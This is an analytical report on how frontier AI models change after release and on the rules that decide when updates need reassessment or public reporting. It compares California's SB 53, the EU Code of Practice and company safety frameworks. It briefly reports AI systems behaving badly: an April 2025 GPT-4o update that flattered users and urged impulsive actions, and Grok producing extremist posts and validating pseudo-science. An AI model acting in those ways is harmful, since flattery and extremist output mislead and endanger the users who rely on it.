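# Company-set criteria for when an updated frontier AI model must be reassessed and disclosed

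## How frontier models change after release, and what developers publish about them

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually test it for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and publish a report on the results. They continue to change the model after release. Suppose a company alters a released model ten times in a year, calls each change minor, and publishes only one risk report, in January. Much testing is never published, so an outsider who reads that report cannot tell whether the company has assessed the model people are using in December or looked at each change only closely enough to call it minor. California's frontier AI law requires a new public report when a model is "substantially modified", and leaves large developers to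 say how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in the year after launch. The model kept the same name throughout, and an update often combined many small training adjustments that staff had tested separately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, finds that capability gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

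### What a developer can change

A model consists of numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts. Bengio and colleagues explain that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, the product people use, is a larger system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers can change either the model or the system.

| Change | What the developer does | Weights | What it can alter |
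|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards it for good answers | Change | Skills, tone, readiness to refuse |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, and may serve the student instead | Change | Cost and speed; many skills carry over, refusals may not |
| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Fixed | Tone, length, treatment of topics, sometimes quality |
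| Tools and scaffolding | Adds software around the model, such as memory, web access or a control loop | Fixed | What the model can carry out without a person's help |
| Computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer or try again | Fixed | Success on hard problems |
| Safeguards | Adjusts filters, monitoring or account checks | Usually fixed | Which harmful requests get through |
| Access | Opens the model to more people, or lets them download it | Fixed | Who can misuse it, and whether the developer can withdraw it |

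The size of a post-training change is a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. Distillation can also require little training data. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

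### Fixed weights, changed behaviour

The remaining changes in the table can be made without altering the model's weights, and some have had drastic results. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, produced extremist posts for 16 hours. In a statement that appeared in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the Grok team blamed a code update that had restored old instructions. Wccftech quoted the team as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

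*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 validated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the public website, the mean score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks in autumn 2025. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, it stayed at 24.8. xAI documented no version change. The paper infers an unannounced configuration change, partly from a post shared by Musk that cited internal sources. This evidence makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

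A model's capability also depends on the settings it runs with. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That figure is an average with wide variation, based on only 12 problems, and the extra budget added almost nothing on a set of medical questions. On the hacking exercises, which matter more for safety, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. A test that stops earlier therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and a developer that later allows more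 computation may release abilities that its own tests did not reveal.

Scaffolding, the software around a model, can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Puzzle scores do not measure danger, and scaffolding probably affects most skills less. Still, a developer that assesses a model with one set of scaffolding and releases it with another has not assessed the system it released. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era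 of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers should evaluate the configuration they will deploy, including its memory, tool policies and workflows.

Even the developer may struggle to detect such effects. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed. Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and the prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.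 An unnoticed rise in ability would be more worrying than this decline, and users have less reason to complain about one.

Safeguards and access also change the risk, by affecting who can use the model's abilities rather than the abilities themselves. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API does not. Access can shift the risk further. A model that was acceptable when only a few vetted customers could use it poses a different problem once anyone can download it, because the developer cannot take it back.

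### Fixed names, changed weights

The model behind a name can also change while the name stays the same. Software can usually request a model by an alias or by the name of a dated snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programs built on language models, illustrates this with GPT-4o. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one snapshot.

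DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes, but a customer who never read the notes might not have known that the model had changed.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored nine companies that offer models through an API. Eight keep a public log of changes, but only two flag the safety-relevant ones. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the company's published safety evaluation, so the December customer in the opening example has to take the company's word for it. This isn't evidence that any company has swapped a model. One rater assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited the evidence.

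### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the earliest from September 2023. A typical framework lists the dangers the developer tests for, when it tests, what protections it will add, and when it would halt a release. Nine of the twelve cover the timing or frequency of evaluations. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Developers also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) describes a developer that announced a new schedule for risk reports without mentioning that it had dropped a rule that tied full assessments to a fourfold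 rise in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. "Critical" covers, for example, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards during development as well. A model can improve a great deal without triggering new protection if it stays below the next threshold, while a slight update can trigger it if the previous version was close. An old test result is therefore useful only to someone who knows roughly how far below the threshold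 the model was.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and under California's law the card can double as the required transparency report. Cards for major releases are long, with about forty pages for GPT-5 and more than two hundred for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to Abraham and Bucknall. They can still be vague about what the developer tested. OpenAI uses the labels "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" in the GPT-5 card but offers dated snapshots in its API, and readers cannot match the labels to the snapshots. Anthropic states that it ran its Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, which makes them a cautious upper estimate for the released model. In its sycophancy post, OpenAI wrote that it describes its safety testing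 in system cards for "big new launches". It published release notes for the updates in between, and admitted that these had told users too little.

### Three separate decisions

After changing a model, a developer has to decide whether to test it again, whether to publish anything, and whether to change its safeguards. Companies often answer these questions differently for the same update, though public debate tends to treat them as one. OpenAI tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o before release, with automated evaluations, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. On the Sunday after the rollout, it rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and it started a full rollback the next day, well before it fully understood what had gone wrong.

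A materiality trigger, a stated condition under which a change counts as large enough to require action, may govern only testing, only publication or only safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The developer could keep that promise without publishing anything. California's rule on modified models concerns publication, while capability thresholds mostly concern safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall propose a separate trigger for each duty. A marked shift in capability or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. Their numerical thresholds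 are only illustrative, but separating the duties is still useful, because a company's statement that an update fell below its threshold tells readers little unless they know what crossing it would have required.

Developers often can't tell whether a change was large without fully testing the updated model. A rule that requires full tests after large changes therefore has to rely on something the company knows beforehand, such as the amount of extra training or the results of a quick screening test. Either can miss what a full assessment would find.

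### What "material" means

In regulation, a fact or change is ordinarily material if it is important enough to alter the decision of the person the information is for. California's law counts the computing used for fine-tuning and "other material modifications" towards a model's total but does not define "material", according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack, a legal database.

In the ordinary sense of the word, whether an update is material depends on who is reading about it and what they are deciding, as well as on its size. Anthropic's cut in default reasoning effort mattered a good deal to programmers choosing a tool, but hardly at all to an official worried about biological weapons. That official might find a modest gain in laboratory troubleshooting decisive, though most customers would not notice it. Readers of a public risk report know the model only as the last report described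 it, so the relevant change for them is the model's total change since January, including the nine versions they have not seen.

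## The legal tests in California and Europe

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code contains its definitions, and section 22757.12 sets out developers' duties. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the same companies, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Under both systems the developer makes the first judgement about whether an update matters, but the tests it must apply are different.

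### California's report on new and modified models

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's *§ 22757.12* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

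A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns severe risk. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

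The statute doesn't prescribe any tests. The summaries cover assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework, so the content of a report on a modified model depends on the framework's rules for modified models. If those rules allow staff to reuse an old assessment, the new report can apparently summarise it.

Large developers must also describe in their published framework how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". They must comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. A company can therefore loosen its criterion, but it must publicly justify the change if it is material. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.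 These provisions constrain a company that writes a strict criterion and ignores it much more than one that writes a lax criterion and follows it.

Following the criterion may not be a complete defence, however. The duty to report on substantially modified models is in a separate subdivision, and nothing in the statute makes the developer's determination final. A court could in principle find that a modification was substantial even if it did not meet the company's published criterion. Without a definition, the court would have little to rely on except the ordinary meaning of the words and industry practice.

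### What the statute leaves open

The definitions section at Counsel Stack covers twelve terms, including "model weight" and "property". "Substantially modified" is not among them, and neither is "new".

The statute also sets no baseline for judging an update. An "existing frontier model" could be the version customers were using yesterday or the version in the last transparency report. If a developer changes its model ten times after a January report, the choice of baseline may decide whether it ever has to report again. Using the January version better serves the report's purpose, since readers have no other description to update, but the ordinary meaning of the words is probably the version that the update replaces. A large developer can settle the matter in its framework, and nothing in section 22757.12 prevents it from comparing each update only with the version just before it. A separate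 bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses a fixed reference point, a frontier model "previously evaluated by the developer".

Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom. They too must report when they deploy a substantially modified model, but only large developers must publish a framework, so a smaller one never has to disclose what it counts as a substantial modification. A well-funded start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 operations long before it earned $500 million a year. Outsiders would then have no published standard for judging whether it had reported every substantial change.

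SB 53 does not clearly require developers to count changes that involve no training, such as a new system prompt, new tools or a larger computation budget per answer. The statute can defensibly be read either way. It defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, which could include the software around the weights. But its definition of a frontier model depends on training, and the modifications it names are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

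The definition of "deploy" narrows the duty further. A developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. If a company releases a model to fifty vetted customers, publishes its report, and six months later opens the same model to everyone or posts the weights for download, it has deployed the model more widely. But the statute's wording doesn't require another report, because the model is neither new nor modified.

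The definition of "deploy" does not cover a model that staff use only inside the company. For internal use, a large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. This requirement does not depend on anyone deciding whether a change to the model was substantial. However, the summaries go to the state rather than the public, and a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The legislature did not set a similar schedule for deployed models.

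### Computation adds up, modification may not

SB 53 counts small changes together in one place, the running total of computation that determines whether a model is a frontier model. That total includes fine-tuning. If a company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and each later update adds 0.02 × 10^26, the fifth update brings the total to exactly 10^26, which isn't enough because the total must exceed the 10^26 threshold. The sixth update makes the model a frontier model and the company a frontier developer.

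Once a model has passed the computation threshold, the running total of computation has no further effect, because the reporting duty isn't tied to it. A developer could double the computation in a frontier model through a year of updates without reaching any stated point at which it must report.

Lawyers could use this contrast to argue either side. One argument is that the legislature treated a model as the sum of everything the developer has done to it, so the developer should judge modification the same way. The reply is that the legislature said so explicitly when it wanted changes added together, and the reporting duty has no such wording. The reply seems at least as strong, because the provisions on scope and modification are separate and have separate wording. Even if the cumulative reading won, a test based on computation alone would miss consequential adjustments that use little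 computation.

### Where the phrase came from

California already had a law with a similar trigger, AB 2013, which requires developers to post documentation about their training data. According to the digest of SB 53 hosted by CalMatters, a news organisation, they must do so each time they make available a generative AI system or service, or a "substantial modification" to one.

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 defines a substantial modification. Under section 3110 of the Civil Code, it is a new version, release or other update that materially changes the functionality or performance of the system or service, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This is much broader than anything in SB 53 because it covers systems and services as well as models, so a product change that left the weights alone could qualify. Borrowing the definition would settle what kinds of change count, but not the baseline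 for measuring them. It might make the baseline problem worse, because each update must make a material change on its own. Ten smaller updates would not qualify, even if their combined effect was material.

The phrase "substantially modified" was in SB 53 before the bill was final. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that required large developers to report before they deployed "new or substantially modified foundation models". That draft set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 people, compared with 50 in the enacted law. By the time of an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill had extended the duty to smaller companies by applying it to "a frontier developer", and had changed "foundation" to "frontier" but kept "substantially modified".

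SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This threshold determined which models the bill covered, so it was not a direct precursor to SB 53's reporting trigger, but it gave developers a figure they could check. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists other requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training and annual third-party audits. The audits would have been required however small the year's changes were.

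### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act did not require a transparency report, and the amendment added a requirement that mirrors California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the amended act also matches California in requiring a large developer's framework to cover when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

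Unlike the two California sections, New York's act gives an agency the power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this power belongs to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes it as covering whatever rules the office needs to implement the act. This could matter a good deal, because the office could plausibly define "substantially modified", or name the baseline, without waiting for the legislature.

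The Illinois legislature sent SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to the governor on 26 June 2026. The engrossed version of the bill, which preceded the final one, also copies California's reporting trigger and the duty to describe a criterion almost word for word. It adds that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, an independent auditor would check compliance each year.

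Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. The engrossed bill sets no separate, later start date for the transparency report. If the enacted law kept that structure, Illinois would require developers to report on each substantially modified model for a year before requiring them to explain what they take "substantially modified" to mean. The gap would matter less because California's law requires large developers to publish a criterion anyway.

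Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' laws to work as a de facto national standard because companies will run the same models everywhere. If so, a good definition, which all three laws now lack, could spread from one state to the others.

### Europe's test: does the old assessment still hold?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, turns this requirement into detailed commitments for companies that sign. Independent experts drafted the chapter on the assumption that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

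Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment and send a Model Report to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. In the report, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that its justification depends on the model being unable to complete a certain laboratory task unaided.

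Everything that follows depends on this justification. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have changed materially, for instance through post-training, more tools or more computation per answer.
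- People are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Only two of the five necessarily involve a change to the model or the way people use it. An unchanged model can need a new report because researchers have found a better way to test it. If the developer deliberately changes the model and this triggers an update to the report, the developer must finish the full assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

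The Code doesn't expect a full assessment after every change. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at "trigger points" that they describe and justify in their frameworks. They may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or affordances. If a lighter test produces a worrying result, the signatory must widen its assessment or start a full one. Signatories must also monitor models in use, partly to learn whether a report needs updating. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented analysis of real-world use as one monitoring method.

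This arrangement handles accumulated changes better than California's does. The justification is a fixed document, so a signatory would naturally compare the tenth update with the assumptions in the January report rather than with the ninth update. The signatory still has to notice that those assumptions have failed, and the Code doesn't define "materially". But the signatory has had to write down in advance the conditions that would change its conclusion, and the AI Office has a copy.

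### The six-month check

Measure 7.6 also contains a time limit. If a model is among a signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Three exceptions apply:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report or update.
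2. The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model for every risk the signatory has identified.

The exception for unchanged models refers explicitly to the last report and omits the word "materially". On its face, it therefore doesn't apply if the model's capabilities have changed at all since that report, even through a series of small updates.

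The exception for an imminent successor is easier to exploit. A developer that releases a more capable model every month would never have to provide a six-month update. If it reports on model A in January, the update falls due in July, but another release is then less than a month away, so the exception applies. The same is true of model B in August and of every model after that. By July, A has probably also dropped out of the group of "most capable" models, which removes it from the six-month rule anyway.

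Whether that matters depends on model A's successors. Each new model needs its own full assessment and report before release, so the AI Office would receive a new report every month instead of two a year. If the newest model is the most dangerous one available and its report is sound, most of the gap closes. But customers may keep using A for years, with weaker safeguards or different tools, and a report on model G need not reassess A. The developer must still update A's report if its justification fails, but has to notice the failure without a scheduled check.

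The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations, and a month has only about 21. A developer that releases a model every month would therefore have to test each one while still building it, or rely heavily on earlier assessments. The Code also allows the developer to deliver a full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report first. The full report on one model could then arrive about a week before the next release.

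The word "model" is also ambiguous. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider builds from one large initial training run as a single model. Under the Code's glossary, a model can have many versions, but in comparisons between models the word means a single version. A developer that applies more post-training every month and sells the result under a new name could be tempted to call the next release a "more capable model" to avoid the six-month check, and then call it the same model to avoid the full report that a new one requires. Signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which should rule this out, but it would be better if the exception to the six-month check applied only where the successor had its own full report.

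### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Beyond the six-month check, the exception for similarly safe models also lets a developer skip independent external evaluation and not publish a summary of the model's report. To claim it, the developer compares the model with a "safe reference model" and must show three things for the risk in question. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur. Second, the model scores no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. Third, no known difference between the two could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that add no material risk, but must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

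A model can serve as a reference only if the developer has good visibility into how it works and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It must also either have completed the full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. Models that qualify by release date may never have had a full assessment under the Code, but their scores are fixed at mid-2025 levels, so they are useless as references for models near today's frontier.

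Requiring the reference model to have a completed assessment limits drift. Suppose version A has been fully assessed and scores 40 on a hacking benchmark. Version B scores 41, and the developer disregards the difference. Version C scores 42, two points above A. If B could serve as the reference, C would have gained only one point, and the developer could keep disregarding one-point gains indefinitely.

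The better reading of the Code is that A remains the reference because B has not completed the full assessment. B relied on its status to skip parts of the process, and the Code elsewhere refers to such omissions as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. However, the Code doesn't expressly forbid B from becoming a reference, and B will also have a Model Report. If the AI Office said in guidance that A remains the reference, it would close the most obvious route by which small changes could add up under the European rules.

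### One model for life, and the one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with its large initial training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that later work by the original provider is therefore "never a new model". The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

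The advantage of this broad definition is that a provider can't shed its obligations by declaring that an updated model is a different one. The provider must assess systemic risk continuously for as long as the model lasts and keep its technical documentation up to date. A provider whose planned training falls below 10^25 operations must still monitor the total throughout the lifecycle, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model reaches the threshold or is going to. As in California, then, whether the law applies depends on cumulative computation. The disadvantage is that an update never triggers a full assessment merely by being new, so Measure 7.6 alone determines when one is required.

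A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't foresee the risks of such large modifications, and concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

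*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that the firm's lawyers have seen institutions use fine-tuning to change a model's capabilities materially and quickly, with modest data and far less than a third of the original computation. This is an objection to the one-third rule, and it fits the evidence on distillation. The rule is tolerable as a way to spare thousands of small businesses from obligations meant for frontier developers. It would be a bad rule for frontier developers, and the guidelines rightly don't apply it to them.

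### The same changes under both tests

California's test depends on how much the model has changed, while Europe's depends on whether the reasons for accepting the model's risks are still valid. The two tests often but not always give the same result. The entries below follow the wording of each text, which a regulator or court might interpret differently.

| What happens after the January report | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice |
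|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model far better at hacking | New report, if the change is "substantial" | Full assessment and updated report before release |
| A slight gain uses up the last of the safety margin | Possibly nothing, because the change is small | Updated report, because the justification has failed |
| The model learns six more languages but gains no dangerous ability | Arguably a new report | Probably nothing until the six-month check |
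| The developer adds tools or allows more computation per answer | Unclear | Updated report, if the effect is material |
| The developer posts unchanged weights for download | No new report | Probably an updated report |
| Better tests show that the January results were too low | No new report | Updated report, if the error is material |

Europe's test is better suited to severe risk because officials need to know whether the model is still safe enough, and the size of the last change is only a rough guide to that. However, the test is harder for outsiders to apply. Anyone with access to two versions of a model can measure some of the difference between them, but they can't judge whether a justification still holds without seeing it.

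Most people won't see a Model Report, because it goes to the AI Office and a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires much less reassessment, but the reports it does require are public. If a company files a report in January and updates its model ten times that year, the AI Office should normally have received a second full report by July. Someone using the model in December may not have seen that report or a Californian one.

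## The criteria companies have written

California leaves each large developer to set written criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. Several companies already had rules on when to retest their models, the oldest from 2023, but most of those rules don't cover publication. A company can reassess a model when it has used more computation, when a set time has passed, when tests show that the model can do more, when the model nears a risk threshold, or when people gain new ways to use it. It can also rely on its own judgement. Most frameworks combine several of these triggers. They also differ in the baseline they use to measure change, which largely determines whether small changes can add up to a reassessment.

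### Computation

The earliest numerical triggers were multiples of effective compute. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for a full round of tests at every fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the trigger at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation, so a model trained with twice the computation by a method twice as efficient would have reached Anthropic's threshold and passed OpenAI's.

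Before it runs any tests, a company can check whether effective compute has risen by a set multiple. Staff also have less room to argue about this than about whether a gain is "material", although estimating the efficiency of a new method takes some judgement. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, staff compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so increases could accumulate. Three updates that each raised effective compute by 60% would together have crossed the fourfold threshold.

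The fourfold interval originally came with a safety margin. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions an earlier sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. A model that passed its tests with this buffer could be scaled up to four times the effective compute before the next round and still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a specific size. It kept the fourfold interval until version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

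Compute is a poor trigger for reassessing a released model after updates, because updates seldom use much of it. To reach a fourfold increase through updates alone, a developer would have to add three times the effective compute used for the assessed version. The rule was therefore much more likely to apply to a new generation of models than to an updated version of an existing one.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each dropped their numerical trigger for reassessment. OpenAI now asks whether a deployment might reach a capability threshold, Google DeepMind looks for a material increase in performance, and Anthropic relies mainly on regular reports. Naver, a South Korean internet company, still had a multiple when METR compiled its comparison in December 2025. It aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and it listed computation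 as one possible indicator of performance.

Meta has since introduced a computation trigger for publication. In version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, Meta promises a "preparedness report", its name for a public report on severe risks, when a significant update involves "a substantial increase in computing resources". Meta gives no number for "substantial", but it uses a good baseline, the cumulative computation behind the last version that had a published report. Suppose that version took 100 units and Meta then makes ten updates of 5 units each. No update adds more than 5% to the version before it, but the tenth brings the total to 150, and Meta has to consider whether a 50% increase is substantial.

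Meta doesn't define "substantial", so it could decide that a cumulative increase of 50% or even 100% doesn't qualify. The wording also applies the comparison only to a release that "entails a significant update". The text allows staff to judge significance by the latest release alone, in which case an update of 5 units may never qualify and staff may never check the cumulative total. It also allows them to judge significance against the last reported version, which would be more sensible, since Meta presumably chose a cumulative baseline to catch gradual growth.

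### Elapsed time

A time limit catches changes that seemed unimportant when they happened. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month limit alongside the fourfold rule, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to evaluate frequently rather than test more comprehensively and improve their methods.

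Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company, as quoted by METR, said it used calendar time because it had no metric for the improvements themselves. Calendar time was a crude substitute, since a company can do a great deal of post-training in six months or very little. But the requirement applied without anyone having to decide that a particular update mattered.

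Anthropic changed the system again in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model then on public release. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if Anthropic determines that they pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic published a report in January and then updated a model ten times, it would have to publish another by July, regardless of how it judged the updates.

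Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports deals with accumulated updates better than any trigger that waits for a large change, but it doesn't set when models must be tested. A Risk Report must present evaluations and their results for each model it covers. The policy doesn't limit how old those evaluations can be, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping. It could therefore base its account of an updated model partly on tests of an earlier version.

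Under the framework that METR quotes, Microsoft runs a preliminary screen, called a "leading indicator assessment", at least every six months on each model within the framework's scope. The screen is meant to measure accumulated gains from fine-tuning, tools and other changes after initial training. A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screen then gets a deeper assessment. The schedule doesn't oblige Microsoft to tell the public what it finds.

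OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to determining every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It restates the three exceptions in the EU Code but loosens the one for unchanged models, so that it applies if capabilities "have not materially changed since the last update". The EU version does not include the word "materially" and also requires the model's tendencies and affordances to be unchanged. Under OpenAI's wording, giving an unchanged model new tools might not lead to an update.

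The phrase "the last update" presumably means the last update to the report, which would be a good baseline, but it could mean the last update to the model. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the fuller framework it maintains for the EU, so staff may be following wording that is stricter and clearer than the public version.

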